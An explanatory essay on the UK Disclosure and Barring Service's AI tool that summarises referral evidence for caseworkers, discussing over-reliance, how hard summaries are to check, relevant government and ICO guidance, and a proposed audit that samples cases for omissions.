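Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, published details of such a tool in October 2026. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how the software attaches a summary of the evidence in a referral, with citations, when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month. They make every decision themselves and must still review the source material. The DBS lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk, to be managed by training, guidance, oversight and quality checks.

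Suppose a tool like this summarised a call for Dana as "concerns about supervision" but left out that the caller had seen a bruise. The tool made no recommendation, so she would not be accepting one if she closed the case, or rejecting one if she found the mention of the bruise in the transcript and added it. A log of every edit would mostly contain changes of wording. If the office required a reason for each edit, Dana would have to explain adding the bruise but not leaving it out. With ten statements in each of 60 summaries, she could let a statement pass without explanation 600 times a day.

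Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, explain why summaries are hard to check. A risk score can be checked against what happened, but a summary has no settled standard of correctness. It can mislead by leaving out or overstressing evidence, even if every statement in it is true. Illingworth makes the same point about the DBS's automated checks, which test whether the summary matches the passages the software retrieved but can't show that it retrieved the right ones.

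Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the problem. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, the government's AI Playbook of February 2025 says that a person must review generative AI output before it leads to an irreversible action, such as sending an email or changing a record. This adds a step to following the machine, whereas an override form adds one to departing from it. ICO's *What is ADM* says that summarising a meeting, for example, in most cases falls outside the rules on automated decisions because it is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone. A summary that shapes a barring decision is a harder case. Neither the Playbook nor the ICO document appears to define an override of generated text. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the ICO's final guidance is expected later in 2026, with a statutory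 code of practice to follow.

Until there is an agreed definition, it may be more useful to look for omissions than to count edits. The DBS could have a caseworker read a random 5% of referrals without the software's summary, list the facts that matter, and then compare the list with the summary. That would be 60 cases a month, or about four-fifths of one caseworker's time if each takes as long as an ordinary case.
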